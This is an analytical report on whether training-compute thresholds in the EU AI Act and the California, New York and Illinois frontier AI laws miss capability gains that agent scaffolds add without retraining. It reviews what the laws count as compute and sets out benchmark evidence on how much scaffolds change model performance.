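# Whether compute-based regulatory thresholds miss capability gains from self-improving scaffolding

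## Training compute, legal thresholds and the software around a model

A compute threshold is a rule that attaches legal duties to an AI model once the computation used to train it passes a set amount. The European Union's AI Act contains one, and so did a 2023 United States executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025. Most people who use a language model for serious work run it inside other software that supplies instructions, carries out actions and feeds the results back. Developers call this software a scaffold or harness. A better scaffold can let the same model complete harder tasks with no further training, and AI agents can now rewrite scaffolds themselves. People may therefore be able to do more with a model while its training compute stays the same.

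### What training compute counts

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), measures how badly the model predicted each next token, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Running the trained model on new text is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

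Both activities consist of arithmetic, counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one arithmetic operation on numbers in a computer. Training compute is a total, not a speed, and Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one NVIDIA A100, a widely used AI chip, running for a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, which comes to about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a week would take roughly 53,000 of these chips running at their rated speed, which no real training run attains.

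Two approximations cover most of what follows. Both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Passing text through a model once takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, because each weight enters into one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and costs about twice as much again. Two plus four makes six:

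- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so only the active parameters count toward the compute per token. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) uses the same 2 FLOP per parameter to estimate the cost of serving a model.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is somewhat under the EU threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would be just over. Running the model takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so an agent that processes a million tokens on one task uses 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Thirty million such tasks would equal the training run. The task's actual compute is higher because the formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the ones before it. Kaplan and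 colleagues could neglect that term with texts of 1,024 tokens, but it can be substantial for an agent with a long history.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Laws use training compute as a threshold mainly because it goes together with capability. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as compute grows, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the compute, used efficiently, cuts the error by about 11%. The link between prediction error and useful or dangerous skills is looser.

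More recently, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. At the frontier, they attribute 80 to 90% of performance differences to training compute, though this estimate comes from breaking down the scores of two leading models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Across all 809 models, the share is only 32%. Even among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. So compute is a good guide to which models lead the field but a rather poor guide to performance below the frontier, where a model just under a fixed threshold will sit once the frontier advances. Because the scores come from models answering questions,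 they do not show how well training compute predicts the performance of an agent equipped with tools.

The other reasons are practical. A developer can calculate training compute from the model's size and data, or from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method, with a margin of error of 30%. Because companies book chips long before a large run, they can estimate the figure before training starts. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider can check how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. A developer who cuts training compute to stay out of scope will generally get a weaker model, whereas gaming a benchmark doesn't generally weaken the model. Training compute also tracks cost. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic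 rental prices, 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, more than most universities and small firms can afford.

The lawyers and researchers who defend thresholds acknowledge that training compute does not measure risk. Heim and Koessler call it a "very crude proxy" because compute correlates imperfectly with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. They propose using the threshold as an initial filter. A developer that crosses it would have to notify a regulator and test the model, and the test results would then determine which safety measures are necessary. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires a platform to assess its risks once it has 45 million monthly users in the Union. Pistillo and colleagues, at the Institute for Law & AI, likewise treat a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

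On this reading, a threshold can be fairly inaccurate and still be useful. If it covers a harmless model, the result is some extra paperwork and testing. A dangerous model that stays below the threshold is a more serious problem, because there may be no other check to catch it.

Heim and Koessler also want to count only the compute used in the main training run, known as pre-training, and leave out later enhancements. They argue that the known scaling laws describe pre-training and that re-measuring every modified version of a model would be impractical. They accept that enhancements can raise capability significantly, and expect testers to apply them during evaluations. This is reasonable for models that cross the threshold, but the rule does not prompt anyone to evaluate models that stay below it, so it would not lead to tests of those models with better scaffolds.

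### What a scaffold is made of

The parts of a scaffold are easiest to see in coding agents. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a deliberately small agent that Valente built for teaching and research. Ark is 1,471 lines of Python around a commercial model, gpt-5.4-mini. One of its tasks was to fix an off-by-one error in the pagination of a small online shop's product catalogue.

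Ark first sends the model a system prompt, 33 lines of instructions that it resends with every request. The prompt assigns the model the role of coding assistant, lists the permitted actions, and requires each reply to contain one brief thought and one action. The user's description of the bug follows the prompt.

A model on its own only produces text. When that text names an action, Ark carries it out with one of five tools: list files, read a file, search for a phrase, run the project's tests, or finish. Commercial products usually offer more. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) counts 34 tools in Google's Gemini CLI and 23 in OpenAI's Codex, but only 4 by default in OpenHands CLI.

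The model retains nothing from one request to the next, so Ark records every action and its result. With each new request, Ark sends the four latest steps and a summary of the files and searches already covered. An 18-line control loop assembles this context, sends it to the model, reads the chosen action, runs the tool, stores the output and repeats. The loop stops when the model ends the run or after a set number of steps. Codex CLI and OpenCode, both far larger programs, use the same type of loop.

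When the model finishes, it submits a patch (a list of exact changes to the code) for a completion check. Ark checks that the patch is well formed and fits the files, shows it to the user for approval, applies it to a copy of the project and runs the tests. Success therefore does not depend on the model's own report, and *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) includes a verifier among the components of a harness for the same reason.

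Ark completed 8 of 10 small tasks, with one attempt at each, which shows that the design works but little more. In one failure, the model renamed a function but left the old name in use elsewhere. The visible tests passed and only a hidden set exposed the error, which shows that a completion check can miss faults its tests don't cover.

Two of Valente's repairs to Ark show how a scaffold affects results. The model sometimes proposed edits to files it had never read, so Valente added a line to the system prompt forbidding this. It also sometimes wrote a correct change under a header with the wrong line count, which would have made the whole patch fail. Ark now recounts the lines and corrects the header so that the patch applies. Neither repair changed the weights of gpt-5.4-mini. Such repairs have limits, though. Valente had started with two open-weight Qwen models and found them generally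 unsatisfactory, particularly at keeping to the reply format and writing usable patches.

Fine-tuning is further training of a model's weights on a smaller set of examples. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold, which it divides into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Fine-tuning changes θ, while a scaffold edit changes only Σ.

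Fine-tuning the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is one ten-thousandth of the compute used in its original training, but it is training compute, so a rule can add it to the total. Adding a 20-token line to the system prompt uses no training compute and adds about 4 × 10¹² FLOP of inference to each request. An AI agent that searches for better scaffolds may make a great many requests, but the compute they use is also inference unless someone trains on the results.

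### Three gains a threshold could miss

The worry that compute thresholds miss gains from scaffolding covers three different situations.

A model trained below the threshold may, with a good scaffold, do what otherwise takes a model above it. The threshold has then failed as a filter, and the developer may have no duty to notify anyone or test anything. The further a model is below the threshold, the more the scaffold has to add. To match a similar model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the example model, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, needs an improvement equivalent to 1.7 times as much training compute, while a model at 10²⁴ FLOP needs one equivalent to ten times as much.

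The larger model can also use the new scaffold. If both models improve equally, the smaller one still trails, but it may now be able to do something, such as breaking into a company's network, that lawmakers had associated with models above the threshold. Whether this counts as a miss depends on the threshold's purpose. The EU's threshold is meant to identify models that match the most advanced ones of the day, and the Commission does not regard that as a fixed level of capability. Gains from scaffolding would be a bigger problem for a rule aimed at a particular dangerous ability.

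A downstream developer, who builds on a model that someone else trained, may do no training at all. Valente, for example, wrote Ark around a model that anyone can pay to use over the internet. A company that put a much stronger model into a much better scaffold would also have used no training compute, however capable the product. The model inside may be far above the threshold and its original developer fully regulated, but it is uncertain who is responsible for the combination and whether the original developer could have foreseen it.

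In the remaining case, a model crosses the threshold, its developer tests it with the best scaffolds available and releases it, and half a year later somebody finds a much better scaffold. The threshold triggered an assessment as intended, but that assessment is now out of date. Pistillo and colleagues warn that some capabilities may appear only after later enhancements, such as more effective prompting. Heim and Koessler suggest periodically repeating evaluations of enhanced versions. Training compute cannot indicate when to repeat them, because it stays the same when only the scaffold improves.

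The question and any remedy therefore need to be considered separately for each situation. A lower threshold would cover more small models but still not reach a company that doesn't train models. Regular retesting would keep assessments current, but only for models that already require assessment.

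## What current laws count as compute, and what they leave out

Two compute thresholds for general AI models are in force in December 2026: the EU's, at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's, at 10²⁶. New York and Illinois have copied California's definitions into laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The United States has no federal threshold. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 made developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it, and Congress has passed nothing to replace it.

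*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked order attached any duty to inference compute. The three state laws don't either. A better scaffold can therefore change a company's duties only in some other way. The work of improving it might count towards the training total, the result might count as a modified model, or a regulator might have the power to act below the threshold.

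### The EU's two thresholds

Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The provider is usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. The Act defines these models by their generality, without a compute threshold, so the European Commission added one as an indicator in its guidelines. A model is probably general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A speech transcriber trained with 10²⁴ FLOP still falls outside the definition if transcription is all it does well, while a model below 10²³ falls inside in the unusual case that it can do a wide range of tasks.

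Heavier obligations apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The main test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

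A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission strongly advises such providers to describe the model's expected tool use, along with its size, data and benchmark results. Officials may therefore consider part of what a scaffold adds, but in this procedure only for models that have already crossed the threshold.

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole AI Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and ranked the criteria for systemic risk lower. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but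 that the Commission had not committed to one.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, has applied since 27 July 2026. Mayer Brown (2026) says it aims to simplify implementation and reduce overlap with other rules, and Ansari's September 2026 survey still lists 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold in force. The guidelines quoted here are dated 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown lists guidelines on the same subject under 18 July 2026, which may be an error rather than a new version. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

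### What enters the EU total

One of the Act's explanatory recitals says that the total covers work meant to make the model more capable before its release, and gives fine-tuning, pre-training and the production of synthetic data as examples. The guidelines turn this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

Post-training compute counts because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) both update the weights. The compute models use to generate synthetic data for training also counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes data the developer discards, so a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. A developer who starts from existing weights, or merges several models, must add the compute used to produce those weights.

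Providers may leave out compute used for evaluations and experiments that only inform human researchers. They may also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model that a smaller one learns from, and of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

The guidelines don't mention scaffolds in this list. If a provider runs its model in a harness and then trains on the transcripts, the transcripts are synthetic data, and the compute used to generate them counts. It is less clear whether that compute counts if the provider uses the runs only to select a better harness. The recital could be read broadly enough to cover this, and the exception for human lessons fits poorly when an AI agent edits the harness. However, the rule concerns computation used for training, and all the compute that the guidelines expressly include goes into producing weights. A narrower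 reading that excludes the harness search seems more natural.

The answer makes little practical difference. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP below the threshold. An agent that uses 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per task would have to attempt 20 million tasks for the total to reach it.

### Training methods that strain the count

Changes in training have made total training compute a weaker guide to capability, even before scaffolds are considered. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI and staff of Google DeepMind, describes this problem. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute. Developers have since moved towards methods that yield more capability per FLOP or use compute that the total usually leaves out.

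Reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches models to work through problems at length, is the clearest example of getting more capability per FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while its reasoning model o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o with extra training worth less than 10% of the original pre-training compute. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer, which uses inference compute. EU and state rules count each FLOP of reasoning training the same as any other training FLOP. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, add 10% for reasoning training, and finish at 9.9 × 10²⁴, just under the EU threshold.

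In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. The EU guidelines don't require anyone to add the compute used to train the teacher to the student's total. They are less clear about the compute the teacher uses to process the student's training text.

Suppose a student model with 30 billion parameters is trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A teacher model with 400 billion parameters uses another 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to process the same text and supply the predictions the student learns from. Counting the teacher's compute moves the student from well below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold to above it. The general rule favours counting it, since it contributes directly to what the student learns. But the guidelines' rule on synthetic data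 does not mention predictions like these, which are lists of probabilities rather than finished text.

Generating synthetic data can also use a large share of compute. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 25% of the pre-training budget of Microsoft's phi-4, but considers phi-4 an extreme case. The EU counts this compute, the revoked executive order did not, and the state laws don't mention it. The developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 also used models to generate whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and grading rules. These are harder to fit into any existing definition. Reward models are easier to classify because the EU guidelines exclude the compute used to train them. However, a reward model's quality affects how much another model gains from reinforcement learning, and labs may generate millions of answers to build one.

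The last issue Epoch AI raises is scaffolding, such as Claude Code, Anthropic's software for giving the Claude model access to coding tools. Regulators could amend the list of what counts as compute to include teacher or reward models, but writing a scaffold by hand uses no compute that they could add. Like Heim and Koessler, Epoch AI still considers compute useful as a first filter, combined with evaluations.

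### Modified models and designation below the threshold

A downstream developer who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one under the EU rules if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines again use compute as the indicator, and the modification must take more than a third of the original model's training compute.

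For the example model, a third of the original compute is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 3,000 times the compute needed to fine-tune it on a billion tokens. If the developer neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, the limit is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The limit for modifying the example model would then fall to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, a sixtieth of what it would otherwise be.

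A company that crosses the one-third limit must document its own modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the company also takes on the systemic-risk obligations. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

Writing a new scaffold uses no training compute, so it never reaches the one-third limit. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to weight updates, so an automated harness search does not count either. Someone who builds a scaffold might still arguably be a provider, because one third is only an indicator and a scaffold might significantly change what people can do with a model. However, the guidelines distinguish modifying a model from integrating it into a larger system, and building a scaffold looks like integration. The European Commission's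 *General FAQ* is firmer, stating that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed the one-third limit.

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* confirms that this power extends to models below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. As adopted in 2024, these include the model's autonomy, the tools it can access, its number of users and its training compute.

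Designation is the part of the EU system best suited to gains from scaffolding, but officials have to notice the model first. The obligations begin when the Commission informs the provider, who must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. In principle, a model below 10²⁵ FLOP that matches the most advanced ones has systemic risk even without designation, because the Act's definition depends on capability. But under the guidelines, only compute triggers the duty to notify, so the provider need not report such a model.

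### One definition in three American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model, meaning a general model trained on broad data, whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier model.

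Courts might not treat a new scaffold as a "material modification" under SB 53, even though the phrase could cover one in ordinary English. They often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and the items here, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both change weights. SB 53 also lacks the broader language of SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 1047's definition of "post-training modification" expressly included giving a model tools and combining it with other software. Even if SB 53 does cover scaffolds, it would add only the computing power spent on the modification, which is zero for a scaffold written by hand.

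Under California's law, a company is a frontier developer only if it has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and its own compute use, actual or intended, meets the frontier threshold. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not seem to qualify. California has no counterpart to the EU's one-third rule, so a company that modified a model using half as much compute as the original training could be a provider in the EU and have no obligations in California.

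Under the revenue test, frontier developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates, are "large". They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Smaller frontier developers must publish a more basic transparency report and disclose critical safety incidents. The revenue test applies only to companies that have crossed the compute threshold, so a rich company that builds agents on rented models remains outside the law. A well-funded start-up with little revenue can avoid the heavier duties even if its model is among the most capable.

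New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same compute threshold, revenue test and phrase about material modifications. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. A new state office may add reporting requirements by regulation. It could conceivably require covered developers to report major scaffold changes, but this power doesn't let it redefine who is covered.

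Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the wording on modifications and the $500 million revenue threshold. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from January 2027, and from January 2028 they must also maintain a risk framework and hire an independent auditor each year. KPMG (2026) compares the three laws and finds that they define a large frontier developer the same way, but only New York's includes the university exemption.

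California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the state's definitions. It must consider whether developers can know before training that they will be covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does fairly well on all of these, but a measure that included scaffolds would do badly, because scaffolds appear after training and change often. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, still lists which companies the policy should cover among the choices California has to make.

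### How many models the thresholds catch

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and that two exceeded 10²⁶. These numbers are rising quickly because training runs are getting larger. Kumar and Manning projected total AI compute forward at about 4.1 times a year, assigned 30 to 40% of it to training models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. They forecast these totals for the end of 2028:

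| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast is a rough guide to how many models the laws will cover. It draws on a database of notable models, which misses many less prominent ones, especially those well below the frontier. It also includes models that nobody offers in the EU or the three states. By April 2026, Bertuzzi was reporting that tens of models would probably cross the EU threshold within months.

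None of these figures includes agents built on covered models. Kumar and Manning warned that their forecast might therefore be too low, because the EU's rules could also apply to companies that modify models, for instance by adding scaffolding. Three months later, the guidelines set the one-third limit, which excludes nearly all such companies. These laws will therefore cover more models as training runs grow, but better scaffolding will add hardly any unless officials designate them.

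### Who owes what when a scaffold improves

The table shows how the laws apply to three companies that do no further training. The rented model and the laboratory's own model are each assumed to have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is assumed to have taken 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Case | EU AI Act | California now, New York and Illinois as their laws take effect | Open to argument |
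|---|---|---|---|
| A company builds a strong agent on a rented model | The model's provider keeps its systemic-risk obligations. The agent company has only those for AI systems. | The model's developer keeps its duties. The agent company has none. | Can a large gain without training make the agent company a provider? |
| A company optimizes a harness around an open-weight model below the thresholds | The model's provider has the lighter general-purpose obligations. The harness company has only those for AI systems. | Neither company has duties because of this model. | Can the Commission designate a model because of what it does in another company's harness? |
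| A laboratory improves the harness of its own covered model | The laboratory must keep assessing systemic risk. It need not notify the Commission again. | The laboratory must publish a new transparency report if it releases a "substantially modified version" of the model. | Does a new harness modify the model? |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) likewise says that companies that only build applications on other developers' models, including models accessed over the internet, are not frontier developers. The original developer still has some responsibility for the combination of model and application. SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for "combination with other software". It excludes harm from such a combination only if the frontier model did not materially contribute. A model that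 does the agent's reasoning would normally contribute a great deal.

The EU justifies the one-third rule on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect systemic risk. The provider may also be unable to foresee the effect of an unusually good scaffold, but the rule does not cover the agent company. The guidelines do treat an agent company that trains nothing as the model's provider in one situation, when the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the agent company sells its product there anyway. The agent company then has all of a provider's obligations.

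The gap is largest for open-weight models. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence may even be exempt from the documentation duties. If the Commission designated the model, the provider would lose any exemption and take on the systemic-risk obligations. But it may have no contact with the company that built the harness, and it cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. Annex XIII's reference to tools suggests that officials may look at more than the bare model. It is less certain whether they may attribute to the model the abilities it gains from someone else's software. The states have no equivalent power. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may come to pose catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

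The EU guidelines are clearer about a provider's own model. They treat all of the provider's further development of the model after pre-training as part of a single lifecycle, and the provider must assess systemic risk throughout it. Adding a new harness doesn't start a new lifecycle, but the provider cannot treat its original assessment as final.

The state laws depend on the phrase "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that Illinois does not define the phrase, and neither do California and New York. Their definition of an AI model begins with "an engineered or machine-based system", which could include the harness, but a foundation model must also be "trained on a broad data set", which describes only the weights. A large developer must explain in its own risk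 framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. It could include major harness changes, or count only new weights and publish nothing when the harness improves.

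## How much a scaffold changes what the same model can do

How much these laws miss depends on how much a scaffold adds. Because the thresholds are set in training compute, the most useful measure of a scaffold's effect would be how much more training compute the model would need to do as well without it. Hardly anyone has worked that out for agents. Most researchers keep the model fixed, change the scaffold and report the difference in percentage points, dollars or the length of the tasks an agent can finish.

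### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for improvements made after a model's main training run. They call it the compute-equivalent gain. Start with a model trained efficiently with compute C, add the enhancement and record the new score, P. Then estimate C′, the training compute at which a model of the same family would reach P without the enhancement. If f(C) is the score that unenhanced models reach with compute C, then:

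- compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C = f⁻¹(P) / C

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised the score on that benchmark as much as five times the training compute would have.

Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on published results, looking for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it. In each case, the gain from the enhancement, expressed as a multiple of training compute, must exceed the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's.

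In a scaffold called LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), the model proposes several next steps, tries them, reflects on failures and continues from the most promising. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher than GPT-4 did with only a few solved examples in its prompt. Common estimates of training compute are 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. If those are right, LATS improved GPT-3.5's score by more than the step up to a model trained with ten times the compute, and a model below today's EU threshold outscored one above it. This result holds only for small, self-contained problems and only when GPT-4 lacks the same scaffold. LATS also tries five options at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice for each, so it can use up to 80 times (5 × 8 × 2) the inference compute of a single answer.

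A second estimate for LATS shows how unreliable the method can be. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, LATS scored 71 and a simpler agent scaffold scored 32, a difference of 39 points. With plain prompts, GPT-4 had scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, then 39 points correspond to 10^(39/15), or about 400 times the compute. But that rate is based on only two models, and Davidson and colleagues call the result very uncertain.

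They gave no figure for the other scaffolds they reviewed, either because the data were missing or because the ratio made no sense. A model that can only produce text will never browse a website, however long its training. They suggested comparing one agent scaffold with another instead.

Their survey also covered fine-tuning, tools, prompts and ways of choosing among several answers. Epoch AI puts the typical gain at 5 to 30 times, but such estimates can depend heavily on the models tested. For chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step before answering, the first estimate, based on Google's PaLM models, was above 9 on many benchmarks. The largest PaLM model had been trained on too little data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. With a different set of models and mostly less mathematical tasks, the estimate fell to between 1.2 and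 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, the ratio was meaningless because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) still quote the tenfold gain from LATS as the compute-equivalent figure for an agent scaffold, while noting that scaffolds have become much more complex since 2023. The newer studies, including theirs, measure something other than compute-equivalent gain.

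### The same model in different scaffolds

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and similar issues from twelve open-source Python projects. An agent must write a patch that passes the project's tests. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimated that a good scaffold can raise performance by up to 20%. GPT-4o scored 23% in one public scaffold, SWE-agent, and 33.2% in another, Agentless. Claude 3.7 went from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. The widest gap was for DeepSeek's R1-0528, which scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools and 57.6%, as reported by DeepSeek, with Agentless. But some models often failed to call Epoch AI's tools correctly, so part of such a gap may come from a fault in the connection between model and scaffold.

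In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. It also explained why scores from different organisations may not be comparable. MiniMax, for example, reported a 23-point difference on another agent benchmark from changing only the programming interface through which the test software reached its model. The next month, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together. Scores rose significantly, but the results don't show how much of the increase came from the scaffold.

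Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected such comparisons in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the same standard scaffold. Moving the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, from that scaffold to Claude Code raised its score from 45.9% to 55.4%. This 9.5-point gain is about twice the gap between the highest and lowest of the six models' scores in the standard scaffold.

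A more controlled test used GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each, and had registered the hypotheses and design in advance. The baseline was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model thinks, acts and reads the result. In the second scaffold, a planner sets out steps, an actor carries them out and a rater checks the answer, with the same model in all three roles. In the third, the model writes a plan and then starts afresh to execute it. These are the percentages of correct answers on the harder questions, leaving out attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface:

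| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The largest difference, for Opus, is 28 points if the faulty attempts are left out and 14 if they count as failures. The fault occurred when earlier web addresses had dropped out of the agent's context, which is more likely in long attempts at hard questions. Leaving those attempts out may therefore inflate the two planning scaffolds' scores. The true difference is probably between 14 and 28 points.

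The baseline ReAct agent also had different tools from the other two scaffolds. It had a web browser, while they had a search tool and a text editor. Tools are part of a scaffold, so the gain is real, but it is weak evidence on whether planning helps. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools. Opus's scores with them differed by only 1 point, while Haiku scored 26 points higher with the rater and Gemini scored 11 points lower. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, contrary to the registered plan. A separate planning step might add less to a model with reasoning on, which already plans at length.

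The planning scaffolds used about 9 and 6 tool calls per attempt on the harder questions, compared with 22 for ReAct, and produced less output, so their advantage did not come from the model doing more. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds. Among the Claude models, this held only on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively.

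### Costs and shares of variance

Gundlach and colleagues looked at cost as well as accuracy, using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). HAL records the scores and running costs of 18 models on tasks in coding, web browsing, search and science. Most benchmarks have a specialist scaffold, and most models ran in both that scaffold and HAL's general one, where the model takes every action by writing Python code.

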